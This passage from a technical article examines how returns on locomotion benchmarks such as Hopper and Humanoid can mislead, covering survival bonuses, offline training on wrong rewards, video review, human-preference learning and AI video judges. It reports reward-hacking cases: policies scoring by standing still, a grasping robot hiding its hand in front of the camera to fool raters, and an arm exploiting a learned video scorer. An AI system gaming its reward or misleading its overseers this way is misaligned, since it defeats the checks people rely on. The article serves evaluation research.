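| 200,000 | 312 | 300 | 300 | 12 |
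| 400,000 | 710 | 700 | 700 | 10 |
| 600,000 | 1,002 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,002 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |

The return grows about fiftyfold, almost entirely because the episodes get longer. The forward reward never exceeds 13 points, which is equivalent to about 10 centimetres of travel. A Hopper can cover that distance by toppling forwards, and the forward reward shrinks once the robot stops falling.

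One clue in the curve is that it flattens at 1,000, which is the bonus multiplied by the time limit. A reader can easily miss this if the vertical axis ends near 1,000, or if the graph averages in a few runs in which the policy learned to hop.

Episode length is enough to take Hopper's return apart. Each metre earns 125 points and control costs come to at most 3 points an episode, so

return ≈ steps survived + 125 × metres travelled

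The equation also holds for averages, so readers can work out the mean distance if a paper gives the mean return and the mean episode length. For Humanoid, the return is about 5 points per step plus 83 per metre, minus the control and contact costs. Ant's control costs are too large to ignore, so the researcher has to log them.

### Three Hoppers with the same return

Three quite different Hoppers can each return about 1,000 points:

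| Behaviour | Time upright | Survival bonus | Forward reward | Return | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands for 1,000 steps | 8 s | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 m |
| Hops at 1 m/s for 500 steps, then falls | 4 s | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 4 m |
| Hops at 3 m/s for 250 steps, then falls | 2 s | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | 6 m |

The Hoppers also differ in how they could improve. If they learned to stay up for the whole episode at their current speeds, the fastest would return 4,000 and the slower one 2,000. The standing Hopper already balances perfectly but still has to discover how to hop.

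A learning curve can even fall when the robot starts to do what its designers wanted. If a Hopper that has stood still throughout training starts hopping at 2 metres per second but falls after 200 steps, its return drops from 1,000 to 600, although it has travelled 3.2 metres.

### Thresholds that a standing robot can reach

Researchers often summarise a learning curve by the number of episodes an algorithm needs to reach a certain return. For Humanoid, Mania and colleagues list thresholds of 2,500, 5,280 and 6,000, each used by a different team. A Humanoid that stands still for a whole episode earns almost 5,000, so Mania and colleagues did not consider the first two "meaningful for locomotion" and adopted 6,000.

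The table shows the average speed a robot needs to reach each threshold if it stays up for all 1,000 steps, ignoring costs. The last three rows give thresholds for other robots, which Mania and colleagues took from earlier work.

| Robot | Threshold | Return from standing | Speed needed over a full episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 2,500 | 5,000 | none |
| Humanoid | 5,280 | 5,000 | 0.22 m/s |
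| Humanoid | 6,000 | 5,000 | 0.8 m/s |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,000 | 2.1 m/s |
| Ant | 3,580 | 1,000 | 2.6 m/s |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 1,000 | 3.4 m/s |

A Humanoid can pass a return of 2,500 by standing for half an episode. To reach 5,280 it has to cover 3.4 metres in 15 seconds, and to reach 6,000 it has to cover 12 metres in that time, which is a slow walk. The problem is largely confined to Humanoid because its survival bonus is so large. On the other three robots, standing earns less than a third of the threshold.

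A robot can also pass these thresholds by running and then falling. A Humanoid running at 3 metres per second earns 8.75 points a step, so it reaches 6,000 after 686 steps. Passing 6,000 therefore proves that the robot moved forward, but not that it can finish an episode without falling.

Returns converted to a common scale can have the same problem. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and an "optimal" one scores 1. For Humanoid, these scores correspond to returns of 120 and 5,165, so a robot that earned 5,000 points by standing still would score 0.97. Standing still would score 0.31 on Hopper, 0.27 on Ant, 0.25 on Walker2d and 0.03 on HalfCheetah. The average across all five tasks would be 0.36.

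The 2026 paper's "optimal" values for Hopper and HalfCheetah equal the TD3 reference scores quoted earlier, so its Humanoid value of 5,165 is probably TD3's average return. It is not the highest possible return, since random search had reached 11,600 in 2018. Nothing suggests that the paper's policies stood still, but a Humanoid score close to 1 on this scale cannot rule it out.

One remedy is to tell readers what standing would score. Schulman and colleagues did this in the 2015 TRPO paper, where they noted in the caption to the learning curves that the hopper and walker can score −1 "without any forward velocity" by learning only to balance. The hopper's bonus was +1 a step, so the minus sign probably comes from counting rewards as costs. They also reported that a rival algorithm, natural gradient, failed to produce hopping or walking that made forward progress. Graphs today could mark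 the score for standing with a horizontal line, at 1,000 for Hopper and 5,000 for Humanoid.

### Good scores from the wrong rewards

Li and colleagues found that a policy can score well on these tasks even when it is trained on the wrong rewards. They studied *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns only from recordings of other policies. Each recorded step comes with a reward, which the team replaced with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1.

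"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports results for five algorithms trained on 15 D4RL datasets from Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with ten seeds for each combination. Policies were trained on either the true reward or a wrong one, then tested with the true reward. Many policies trained on wrong rewards scored well, and some scored higher than policies trained on the true reward.

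Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of cautious algorithms and one-sided data. Offline algorithms are usually *pessimistic*, meaning that they assume a low value for any state or action missing from the recordings. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect solves this problem:

maximise the discounted sum of the given rewards, without ever leaving the recorded states and actions

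A recording of Hopper stops when the robot falls, so it never shows the robot lying on the ground. A policy can stay among the recorded states for long only by keeping the robot upright. Li and colleagues call the tendency to stay among these states a "survival instinct". It produces a high return if the recordings also have what they call a length bias, meaning that longer episodes have higher returns. When training on wrong rewards, the team deleted the steps on which the robot fell so that falling would not be among the recorded outcomes.

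*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports episode lengths as well as scores, so the survival bonus can be separated from the reward for moving forward. D4RL scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. The paper lists the corresponding Hopper returns as −20.27 and 3,234.3, so standing still for a full episode scores about 31. The next table applies the Hopper equation to two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI. Its distances are calculated from the paper's averages and do not appear in the paper. "Random" recordings come from an untrained policy, "medium" ones from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" ones from a mixture of policies.

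| Recordings | Algorithm | Rewards used in training | Score | Average steps | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | ATAC | True | 84.8 | 808 | 15.4 m |
| Medium | ATAC | All zero | 94.0 | 1,000 | 16.3 m |
| Random | ATAC | True | 5.6 | 79 | 0.66 m |
| Random | ATAC | Multiplied by −1 | 30.5 | 959 | 0.11 m |
| Medium-replay | PSPI | True | 101.4 | 1,000 | 18.2 m |
| Medium-replay | PSPI | Multiplied by −1 | 31.0 | 1,000 | −0.09 m |

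The surprising result holds on the medium recordings. The recorded Hoppers moved at about 2.1 metres per second and fell after 457 steps on average. With all rewards set to zero, ATAC learned to move at about 2 metres per second for almost the whole episode. The policy trained on the true reward was faster, at 2.4 metres per second, but fell sooner. The zero-reward policy therefore earned the higher return, with about two-thirds of the difference coming from the survival bonus and the rest from travelling a metre farther.

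On the random recordings, by contrast, training on negated rewards raised ATAC's score from 5.6 to 30.5, but the robot had learned to stand and travelled only 11 centimetres instead of 66. Li and colleagues count these recordings among those on which ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally produced "well-performing policies". That description is misleading for locomotion, although it is accurate for the return.

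The deleted falls explain part of that gain. When the team kept the true rewards but deleted the steps with falls, ATAC's score on the random recordings rose to 18.8, again with only about 20 centimetres of travel. The comparison between true and negated rewards therefore changes both the rewards and whether the data include falls. The team also chose each algorithm's settings by score, which favours settings that produce standing over those that produce an early fall.

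HalfCheetah, by contrast, has no survival bonus, and every recording lasts 1,000 steps. Training with wrong rewards on HalfCheetah mostly produced policies no better than ones that copied the recordings. On a mixture of medium and expert recordings, negating the rewards cut ATAC's score from 91.5 to 41.0.

The practical lesson Li and colleagues draw is that a good offline score may owe little to an algorithm's ability to use rewards. They suggest training each algorithm on wrong rewards as a control, and they turn the results into an estimate of how much the recordings help:

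estimated bias = best possible return ÷ (best possible return − worst return from the three wrong rewards)

If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three is 90, the bias is 10. If the worst is 20, the bias is 1.25. A standing Hopper therefore adds little to this estimate, because the formula compares its return with the best policy's rather than with that of a poor policy trained on the true reward.

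Shin and colleagues had already noticed the effect in work on learning rewards from human preferences. On the medium Hopper recordings, the AWR algorithm's return was 1,152 with the true rewards, 1,193 with every reward set to the average, and 964 with every reward set to zero. They concluded that such recordings are unsuitable for testing learned rewards. All three returns are close to 1,000, so without episode lengths we can't tell whether the robot was standing or hopping and falling. Hopping and falling is more likely, at least with zero rewards, because AWR then copies the recordings, which show a hopping robot.

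Later papers have used the result more than they have disputed it. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards to screen its data, on the principle that recordings are unsuitable if an algorithm does well without the true reward. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) also found that offline algorithms tend to withstand small random changes to the rewards, but that large ones make them fail, so it multiplied the range of its random rewards by 30.

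### What averages and error bars leave out

Most learning curves average several runs, and the average may not resemble any of them, as with the mixtures of behaviour that could explain DDPG's scores on Hopper. Averaging also hides sudden changes. In ten runs of Hopper, for example, the robot might at first only stand. It learns to hop after 100,000 steps in one run, after 200,000 in another, and so on up to a million, and each run's score immediately rises from 1,000 points to 3,000. The average rises by 200 points every 100,000 steps, so the curve looks like one robot slowly getting better at hopping.

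With 100 seeds, Mania and colleagues could plot the median and other percentiles, which show how many runs do badly. Among the poor runs, they distinguish seeds that lead to a good policy if training continues for long enough from seeds that lead to a local optimum. A mean curve doesn't separate the two, because both lower it. Small studies can miss either kind. At the 70 per cent success rate of most robots in that test, all three runs in a three-seed study would succeed about a third of the time. At Walker2d's 20 per cent, about half of such studies would have no successful runs.

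Li and colleagues used two seeds to choose PSPI's settings for one set of Hopper recordings with random rewards. The results from those seeds were misleading. They averaged a score of 101.1 and 925 steps, whereas ten new seeds averaged a score of 58.8 and 546 steps.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the runs estimate the mean return, and a significance test assesses whether chance could explain the difference between two algorithms. Neither shows how the robot earned the return. Suppose algorithm A produces Hoppers that stand in place and score 1,000 points, while algorithm B produces Hoppers that travel 4.8 metres in 300 steps, then fall, and score 900. With enough runs, a test will correctly show that A's return is significantly higher, but a reader who wants a robot that hops should still prefer B.

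Standing still can even make a policy's results look more reliable. PSPI's score of 31.0 with negated rewards has a standard error that rounds to 0.0 over ten seeds, because a standing Hopper earns almost the same return every time. Policies that move well can be less consistent. When Mania and colleagues trained Humanoid, the returns within each round of the search varied more as training progressed, because small changes to a high-scoring policy could make the robot fall early.

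In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended summarising a handful of runs with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few extreme runs, but if two of eight Hoppers stand still and the rest hop, it leaves out the two that stand. They also recommended the performance profile, which is more helpful here. It plots the share of runs that exceed each score, so a group of standing Hoppers would show up as a sudden drop near 1,000. A reader would still need the episode lengths or distances to confirm that those robots were standing.

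### Numbers that show what the robot did

Researchers can record several other numbers at little cost. Each exposes some of the behaviours in the earlier sections and misses others.

| Measure | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward terms | A return that comes mostly from the survival bonus | Odd gaits that earn real forward reward |
| Episode length | Early falls hidden by a high speed | Standing, which gets a perfect 1,000 |
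| Distance travelled | Standing, and flailing in place | Falls after a fast start, and sliding on the back |
| Return without the bonus | Standing, which scores about zero | The same things as distance |
| Energy per metre | Flailing limbs and wasted effort | Odd gaits that happen to be efficient |
| Foot contacts | Hopping on one leg, dragging a foot, sliding on the back | Strange movements of the arms or torso |
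| Response to pushes | Policies that work only along a familiar path | Standing, if the robot balances well |

The first four need no new equipment or experiments. On each step, Gymnasium returns a record called `info` along with the reward. According to the Farama Foundation's Hopper page, version 5 added the separate reward terms to this record, as `reward_forward`, `reward_survive` and `reward_ctrl`. The record also includes the robot's forward position. Humanoid already recorded its reward terms under different names, such as `reward_alive` for the bonus. Version 5 renames them to match the other robots, so one short program can log the terms for all the robots.

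Distance and episode length are most informative together. Distance alone ranks the three Hoppers that return 1,000 by speed, with the one that falls after two seconds first, while episode length alone puts the standing Hopper first. Together, the two numbers identify all three behaviours. Subtracting the survival bonus from Hopper's return adds no further information, because the remainder is 125 points per metre minus a tiny control cost. The subtraction is informative for Ant, where a large control cost can turn a modest forward reward into a loss.

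The Farama Foundation's Humanoid page lists both the forward position and the distance from the starting point. A Humanoid that walks sideways can end up far from the start but earns no forward reward. One that walks in a circle may finish the episode with both values close to zero, despite having walked the whole time, so the path is more informative than the final position.

A researcher can measure energy per metre by multiplying the torque at each joint by its rotation speed, adding up the results over the episode and dividing by the distance travelled. The logged control cost is a poor substitute because it depends only on the size of the actions. A bent knee that holds the robot's weight adds to the control cost even though the joint does no mechanical work. When a robot barely moves, as with a standing policy, the distance is almost zero, so energy per metre becomes enormous or meaningless.

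A record of which feet touch the ground at each time step describes the gait more directly. Walking produces alternating contacts, standing produces constant ones, and a HalfCheetah on its back may produce none. Humanoid's sensor readings already include the external forces on each part of the body, including both feet. The Farama Foundation warns that in version 3 and earlier of the environment, these forces can read zero throughout with some newer releases of the MuJoCo interface. A contact log from such a setup would wrongly show that the robot never touched the ground.

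In a push test, the researcher applies a sudden force to the robot's torso and measures how often it stays up and how soon it returns to its previous speed. Measuring the return to speed is essential because a robot that stands with its feet apart may survive pushes that would topple a good runner. A failed test doesn't prove that a policy is bad at the original task, in which nothing pushes the robot.

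The most useful measure is often one that counts the intended behaviour itself. Of the 2026 papers discussed earlier, one measured how long the lunging humanoid spent at the target, and another compared the muscle-driven sprinter with real athletes. Shin and colleagues wanted a swinging pole on a cart to balance or to spin in a chosen direction, and they counted the time steps on which it did. The pole balanced for 111 of 200 time steps under the trained policy, compared with 23 in the random recordings the policy had learned from. For a walking robot, the equivalent might be the number of time steps on which it moves forward, upright, with its feet alternating. Each of those conditions would need a definition, and a policy could still meet them in an unexpected way.

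## What video replay shows and what it misses

Episode length, distance and foot contacts reveal a failure only if a researcher has thought to record them. A person watching a video can notice a failure that nobody expected, such as a swimmer that curls up or a cheetah that runs on its back. Video is therefore most useful early in a project, before anyone knows what to measure. Once a viewer has spotted one Hopper standing still, a researcher can find the others with less effort by checking the distance log.

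### The case for watching

The argument for video is that very different behaviours can earn the same return, and that people often recognise bad movement without being able to define it. Henderson and colleagues asked researchers only in passing to show their policies in action. Their closing recommendations cover algorithm settings, seeds, significance tests and code, but not video.

Reproducibility checklists have also left out video. Joelle Pineau, a member of the same team, drew up the checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced in 2019. Its items include the number of runs and a measure of their spread, but not video. The conference's 2025 checklist doesn't include video either. Robotics conferences such as ICRA accept a video with a submission but generally don't require one.

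A recent Humanoid experiment shows what a reader can miss without a video. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, used PPO to train version 5 Humanoids on four different rewards. After 2.6 million steps, the highest average return was 879, from a policy trained on a reward from Eureka, which uses a language model to write reward code. PPO with an ordinary hand-written reward averaged 667. The Eureka policy earned 4.73 points a step, slightly less than the survival bonus of 5. In 150 test episodes after longer training, Eureka's robots ended within 3 millimetres of where they started, with their legs swinging back and forth on the spot.

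Fu and colleagues worked this out from logged positions and joint speeds, so video wasn't necessary. But someone watching a replay would have seen it within seconds, without having to know which logs to check.

### Choosing what to film

A video of a single good episode proves only that the policy can produce one. The failures described so far suggest a stricter procedure:

1. **Fix the choice in advance.** A rule such as "the first test episode of every seed" stops researchers from picking the most attractive clip, perhaps without meaning to. Henderson and colleagues complained that papers often reported only the best few of several runs, and the same can happen with video.
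2. **Include the median and worst runs.** It helps to rank runs by distance as well as return. A standing Hopper can outrank one that hops and then falls, so the worst run by return may not be the one that most needs watching.
3. **Film checkpoints.** Saved copies of the policy from different points on the learning curve show what the robot was learning as the curve rose. They could also have tested Irpan's guess about how the cheetah came to run on its back.
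4. **Keep filming past the time limit.** Pardo and colleagues note that the Hopper's "photo finish" would generally end in a fall if the simulation continued. A video that stops at the limit cuts off the fall, and an extra second or two would show it.
5. **Say whether exploration noise was on.** Random torques can topple a robot that would otherwise stand, or jolt a stationary one into moving. Filming with and without the noise separates the policy's own behaviour from the effects of the noise.
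6. **Show the speed and the ground.** Hopper takes 125 steps a second, so an ordinary video at 30 frames a second shows about one step in four and can hide fast twitching. Slow motion helps. If the camera follows the robot, the floor needs markings, or running on the spot may look like travel.

Filming every seed is best, because a few videos can miss an uncommon behaviour. If one run in ten ends in an odd gait, five randomly chosen runs will miss it 59 per cent of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Even if ten randomly chosen videos all look fine, the true failure rate could still be about a quarter.

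Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, and the two learning curves were significantly different. Since even an average of five runs can be unrepresentative, a video of one run is unlikely to represent the whole set.

A still image can sometimes replace many videos. Pardo and colleagues published the average final pose of their Hoppers, which shows at a glance the dive at the end of the episode.

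### What people learned to reward by watching

In the best-known test of human viewing, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots without giving the algorithm the benchmark's reward. Instead, a person repeatedly watched two clips, each about 1.5 seconds long, and chose the better one, called it a tie or answered "can't tell".

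A neural network learned to predict these choices. It gave every step a predicted reward, and the sum over a clip determined how likely the person was to prefer it:

probability of preferring clip 1 = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the two sums. If they are equal, each clip has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and if R₁ is larger by 3, clip 1 has a 95 per cent chance. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which caps the probability at 95 per cent however large the difference. TRPO then trained the policy on the predicted rewards while people kept comparing new clips.

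As a baseline, the team replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher benchmark reward. With 700 comparisons, people's choices were usually as useful for training as the program's, or somewhat less useful. On Ant, however, people's choices produced significantly better policies, even though the team scored those policies with the benchmark's own reward. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to having asked people to prefer an Ant standing upright. The benchmark's reward had a similar bonus, but it guided learning less well.

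The result is encouraging, but it rests on a single training run with human feedback, compared with an average of five runs for the program. The viewers also had written instructions to put standing upright first and speed second. These instructions contributed to the result, so the experiment does not show that viewers without them would have reached the same judgement.

The instructions for Hopper instead put moving to the right first and used height only to break ties. They also told people to judge only what happened in the clip, so people should have preferred a Hopper that lunged forward and fell just after the clip ended to one that hopped more slowly. A short clip can therefore favour early gains over lasting ones, much as a low discount factor does.

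Christiano and colleagues compromised on clip length because people needed some time just to understand a very short clip, while longer clips were more informative per comparison but less so per frame. They also found that people could compare two clips consistently much more easily than they could score one consistently. This favours checking replays of two policies side by side.

People could also teach behaviours that are hard to specify. Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright after people made about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the team spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick, with a result that was "a lot less elegant". The team was judging its own method, but elegance is the kind of quality that a return doesn't measure.

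### A hand in front of the camera

The same method also trained a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled viewers into thinking it was holding the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

This is a bigger danger when viewers' choices determine the reward, because training then favours whatever looks right from that camera. Training with an ordinary reward doesn't favour deceptive poses, although a bad angle can still hide a dragging foot. A second camera is an easy precaution. A side view shows most of what matters for the planar robots, but it can hide an Ant or Humanoid drifting sideways or turning.

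Some quantities cannot be seen in a video from any angle. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their tasks because a viewer cannot see torques. In one comparison by Fu and colleagues, the smoother of two Humanoid policies used 43 per cent less mechanical power, although its torques were 6 per cent larger. A viewer might notice that its joints moved more slowly, but could not see that its motors were pushing slightly harder. Faulty contact forces can be just as hard to see, as with the simulated sprinter's heel.

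### Viewers who disagree

How well viewers agree depends on what they are judging. For *AlignDiff* (2023), three people compared the same 100 pairs of clips of moving robots. They agreed well on attributes with detailed guidelines, but less well on "humanness", which is more abstract. For *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), five people compared robot-hand movements, and most of their preferences agreed.

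Fine-grained scores are harder to agree on. *RoboWorM* (2026) tests world models, AI systems that generate video of what a robot would do. Two people rated the physics in 8,093 short segments and gave exactly the same rating only 53.6 per cent of the time. Neighbouring ratings count as disagreement, so this figure may overstate how far apart the raters were.

Written rules can help people judge replays. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) had people compare videos of Ants in a maze. Under its rules, an Ant that walks normally ranks above one that falls, stops or goes the wrong way. If both or neither walk normally, the one clearly nearer the goal ranks higher. A lab could write similar rules for Hopper or Humanoid before anyone watches the videos.

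Even consistent viewers may disagree with the reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human preferences against the task's reward on two sets of recordings of a robot hand turning a pen. The preferences contradicted the reward in 60 per cent of comparisons on one set and 55 per cent on the other. The paper treats this as noise in the labels. But random answers would contradict the reward only about half the time, so people may also have been judging something that the reward does not measure. The figures alone do not show whether the viewers' preferences or the reward better matched what the designers wanted.

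### Highlight reels

Long videos are tedious, so some researchers let an algorithm choose the clips. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments when the choice of action matters most:

importance = value of the best action − value of the worst action

The values are the policy's own estimates of future reward. In the experiments, the algorithm ran 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept the five most important moments, each in a clip of 40 game states. Other viewers saw either the first clips from the games or randomly chosen ones. Participants then chose one of several Pac-Man players to play on their behalf. They picked the better player significantly more often after watching the important moments, and a variant that avoided similar clips worked even better.

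The method does not carry over directly to walking robots. Pac-Man has at most four moves at any moment, while a Hopper can choose any combination of three torques, so a researcher would have to sample actions to estimate the best and worst. The method also needs value estimates, which random search does not produce. When an algorithm does produce them, they may be wrong for the policies that most need checking.

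Important moments can also be unrepresentative. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the states that matter most to both, so their highlights look similar even if one is far better overall. It proposes showing the moments where the two would act differently. For robots, this might mean starting two policies from the same pose and filming what each does next.

An experiment with the video game Frogger shows how strongly the choice of clips affects viewers. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared 11 ways of selecting clips of three trained players. One player was good, one reacted to cars from too far away, and one was penalized so heavily for drowning that it never crossed the river. The analysis covered 77 people, who each saw clips chosen in six of those ways.

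The type of clip changed what people believed about where each player spent its time. The strongest effect was 0.69, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The players were the same throughout, so the differences came from the editing. A researcher who shows only a robot's best moments, or only its falls, could mislead viewers in the same way.

*From Actions to Words* (2025), which proposes written summaries of a policy, still uses highlights as the baseline in its user study. But in a benchmark paper, highlights work best as a supplement to episodes chosen by a fixed rule, because readers need to know how often a behaviour occurs as well as what it looks like.

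### The cost of watching

If no robot falls, one episode for each of the six robots adds up to 171 seconds of video. A study with four algorithms, ten seeds and five checkpoints per run would produce 1,200 such episodes, or 9.5 hours of video at normal speed. A researcher could watch all of it once, but not after every change to the code.

People can compare short clips quickly. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took roughly 35 to 60 minutes. For their Atari games, the team estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. Judging whole videos against a list of questions takes longer. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) reports about 30 hours of human checking for each model it evaluated.

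A quicker plan is to use numerical logs to group runs with similar distance and episode length. A person could then watch one or two runs from each group, plus a few chosen at random in case some behavior doesn't show up in the logs.

### Asking an AI model to judge a video

Researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, to review replay videos. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which GPT-5 receives the robot's instructions and 32 evenly spaced video frames in order. It returns a verdict of success or failure, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason.

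In other set-ups, such as *R2S-Eval* (2026), a model compares videos of two policies that attempt the same task from the same starting position. The videos are shown without names, so the model cannot favour a familiar method. Their order is random, so any bias towards the first video cancels out over many pairs. A statistical model then turns the choices into a ranking, using the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues used to predict human preferences.

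AI models often agree with people about whether a robot in a video has completed a task. *WorldGym* (2025) found that GPT-4o recognised most successes and most failures in both real and simulated videos. In *OSCAR*'s test on 100 real clips, half of them successes, GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 78. In the animation study, three models voted on each video, and the result matched human judgements 87 to 100 per cent of the time.

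Models trained to evaluate videos also do well on videos like those they trained on. The evaluator in *GigaWorld-1* (2026) gave the same score as people on 88 per cent of more than 5,000 videos. The one in *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) put 87.6 per cent of pairs in the same order as people, though the pairs came from only 50 videos.

Such accuracy is useful for screening but not for a final verdict. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs have failed and that a judge is right 78 per cent of the time about failures and successes alike. It will flag about 8 of the failures and 20 of the successes. A person then watches 28 videos instead of 100 but misses about two failures. False alarms can be far more common. In *RoboGaze* (2026), ordinary model judges were right about only 17 per cent of the clips without faults. Adding specialised checks and a critic that reviewed each reported fault raised that figure to 85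 per cent.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. Fu and colleagues paid about 2 cents each time GPT-4o scored a short clip. At that price, scoring one clip from each of the 1,200 episodes would cost about $25.

### Where model judges fail on motion

Nearly all of these tests use robot arms, generated videos or animations, and most are about the outcome. Judging a gait means judging the movement itself, which seems to be harder. *RoboJudge* (2026) compared existing models' ratings of generated robot videos with human ratings. The best correlation was 0.61 for whether the video obeyed physics and 0.73 for the other quality rated. Some models counted the task as complete even though the final state was wrong.

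Fu and colleagues had four models rate about 100 Humanoid clips each for how good the movement looked. All four tended to give higher scores to jerkier movement, with an average correlation of 0.66 between score and joint acceleration. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models treat large, energetic movements as a sign of confidence and small, smooth ones as stiffness.

The results don't show that the models reliably favour jerky movement. The clips came from only two training methods, one of which produced jerkier robots, so the models may have favoured something else about those robots. In a separate test, some policies moved about five or six times as roughly as the team's own but earned almost the same scores, between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 10. The four models' scores for individual clips also agreed no better than chance. Together, the results show that the scores are a poor measure of smoothness.

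The input may be part of the problem. When Fu and colleagues used GPT-4o to score robots during training, each clip had 12 frames and lasted 0.4 seconds, which is probably less than a full stride. A single frame shows nothing about acceleration, and a few frames show little. Longer clips, more frames or a newer model might help, but a simulator can calculate joint acceleration exactly, so there is little reason to use a model to estimate it.

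A video scorer can also have high overall accuracy and still miss the errors that matter. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a model that scores robot videos, on a task in which an arm must open the middle drawer. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. Most failures looked nothing like success, so they were easy to detect and raised the overall figure.

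When Luo and colleagues trained the arm to maximise Robometer's score, it succeeded 10.2 percentage points more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer without completing the task 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's record of success also raised the success rate, with no clear increase in how often the arm opened the wrong drawer.

A judge of walking robots could have the same weakness. It might score well overall because it easily distinguishes a running Humanoid from one on the ground, yet fail to distinguish running from hopping on one leg or dragging a foot. Researchers should therefore test it on these similar gaits and report its accuracy on them separately.

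## Changing the reward, the training or the benchmark

Some faults need only a small fix, such as subtracting the survival bonus during training, raising γ, measuring Swimmer's speed at its head or telling time limits apart from falls. Other remedies change the task more deeply, and most of these help with only one kind of fault. A remedy that helps a learner escape a local optimum, for example, may not fix a reward that omits part of what the designers wanted.

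### Penalising a fallen robot instead of stopping it

The survival bonus traps learners because a fall ends the episode and takes away every later bonus. A researcher can instead let the episode continue and deduct points while the robot is down. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, did this for Hopper. Apart from a penalty on extreme sensor readings, the reward for each step was

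forward speed − 0.005 × sum of squared actions − 10 × max(0.45 − height, 0)

Under this reward, a Hopper that stands still earns nothing, and one that lies with its torso 20 centimetres above the floor loses 2.5 points per step.

Lai, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization*, used versions of Hopper and Walker2d from a 2019 benchmark that also have no termination. Their reward is

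forward speed − 0.1 × sum of squared actions − 3 × (height − 1.3)² + 1

Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the +1, which looks like a survival bonus, adds 1,000 points to every return and no longer affects which policy is best. It can still mislead readers, because a Hopper that stands still at a height of 1.3 metres scores about 1,000, as in the standard task.

The height penalty now discourages falling in place of the fall rule. At 0.7 metres, where the standard Hopper's episode would end, the penalty is 1.08 points a step, which slightly more than cancels the +1. At 0.2 metres it is 3.63 points, for a net loss of 2.63 a step.

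These numbers can make the standing trap worse. Suppose a Hopper moves at 1 metre per second, falls and then lies at a height of 0.2 metres until the time limit. It must stay up for about 784 of the 1,000 steps to earn more than a standing Hopper, compared with 500 under the standard rules. At γ = 0.99, it needs about 153 steps instead of 69. The change helps only if the Hopper learns to get up. If it is back on its foot within 50 steps, it loses about 180 points compared with standing and can make them up in 180 more steps at the same speed.

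Neither reward penalises tilt, so a robot can lean well beyond the standard Hopper's limit of 11 degrees as long as its torso stays high enough. It can also crouch at half a metre without penalty under the 2018 reward. Both papers compare learning algorithms, and neither measures how its new reward affects the gait.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Posture penalties can change which policy is best, as the survival bonus does. *Potential-based shaping*, the 1999 method of Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, avoids this side effect. If Φ is the score, or potential, of a state, the extra reward on each step is

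γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

In the discounted sum over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel. What remains is

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The first state doesn't depend on the policy, so if Φ is zero for every state that ends an episode, the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's discounted sum and can't change how the policies rank.

For a walking robot, Φ might be ten times the height of the torso. The robot then loses points as it sinks and gets them back as it rises, so it gains nothing by bobbing up and down. Rewards without this symmetry are easier to exploit. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

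A survival bonus is not shaping of this kind. While the robot is up, a bonus of b per step equals the shaping reward from a constant potential of −b/(1 − γ), but the bonus omits the reward that the shaping formula would give when a fall brings the potential to zero.

Shaping can help a stuck learner by rewarding early progress, although the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. It can't correct a mismatched objective or an incomplete reward, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. If flailing is the best policy for Swimmer at γ = 0.99, it will still be the best after shaping.

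Time limits complicate this because a robot still up at the last step has a nonzero potential. At γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks that potential to almost nothing after 1,000 steps. Random search doesn't discount, so the potential would reward a robot for finishing in a high position.

### Charging for each reset

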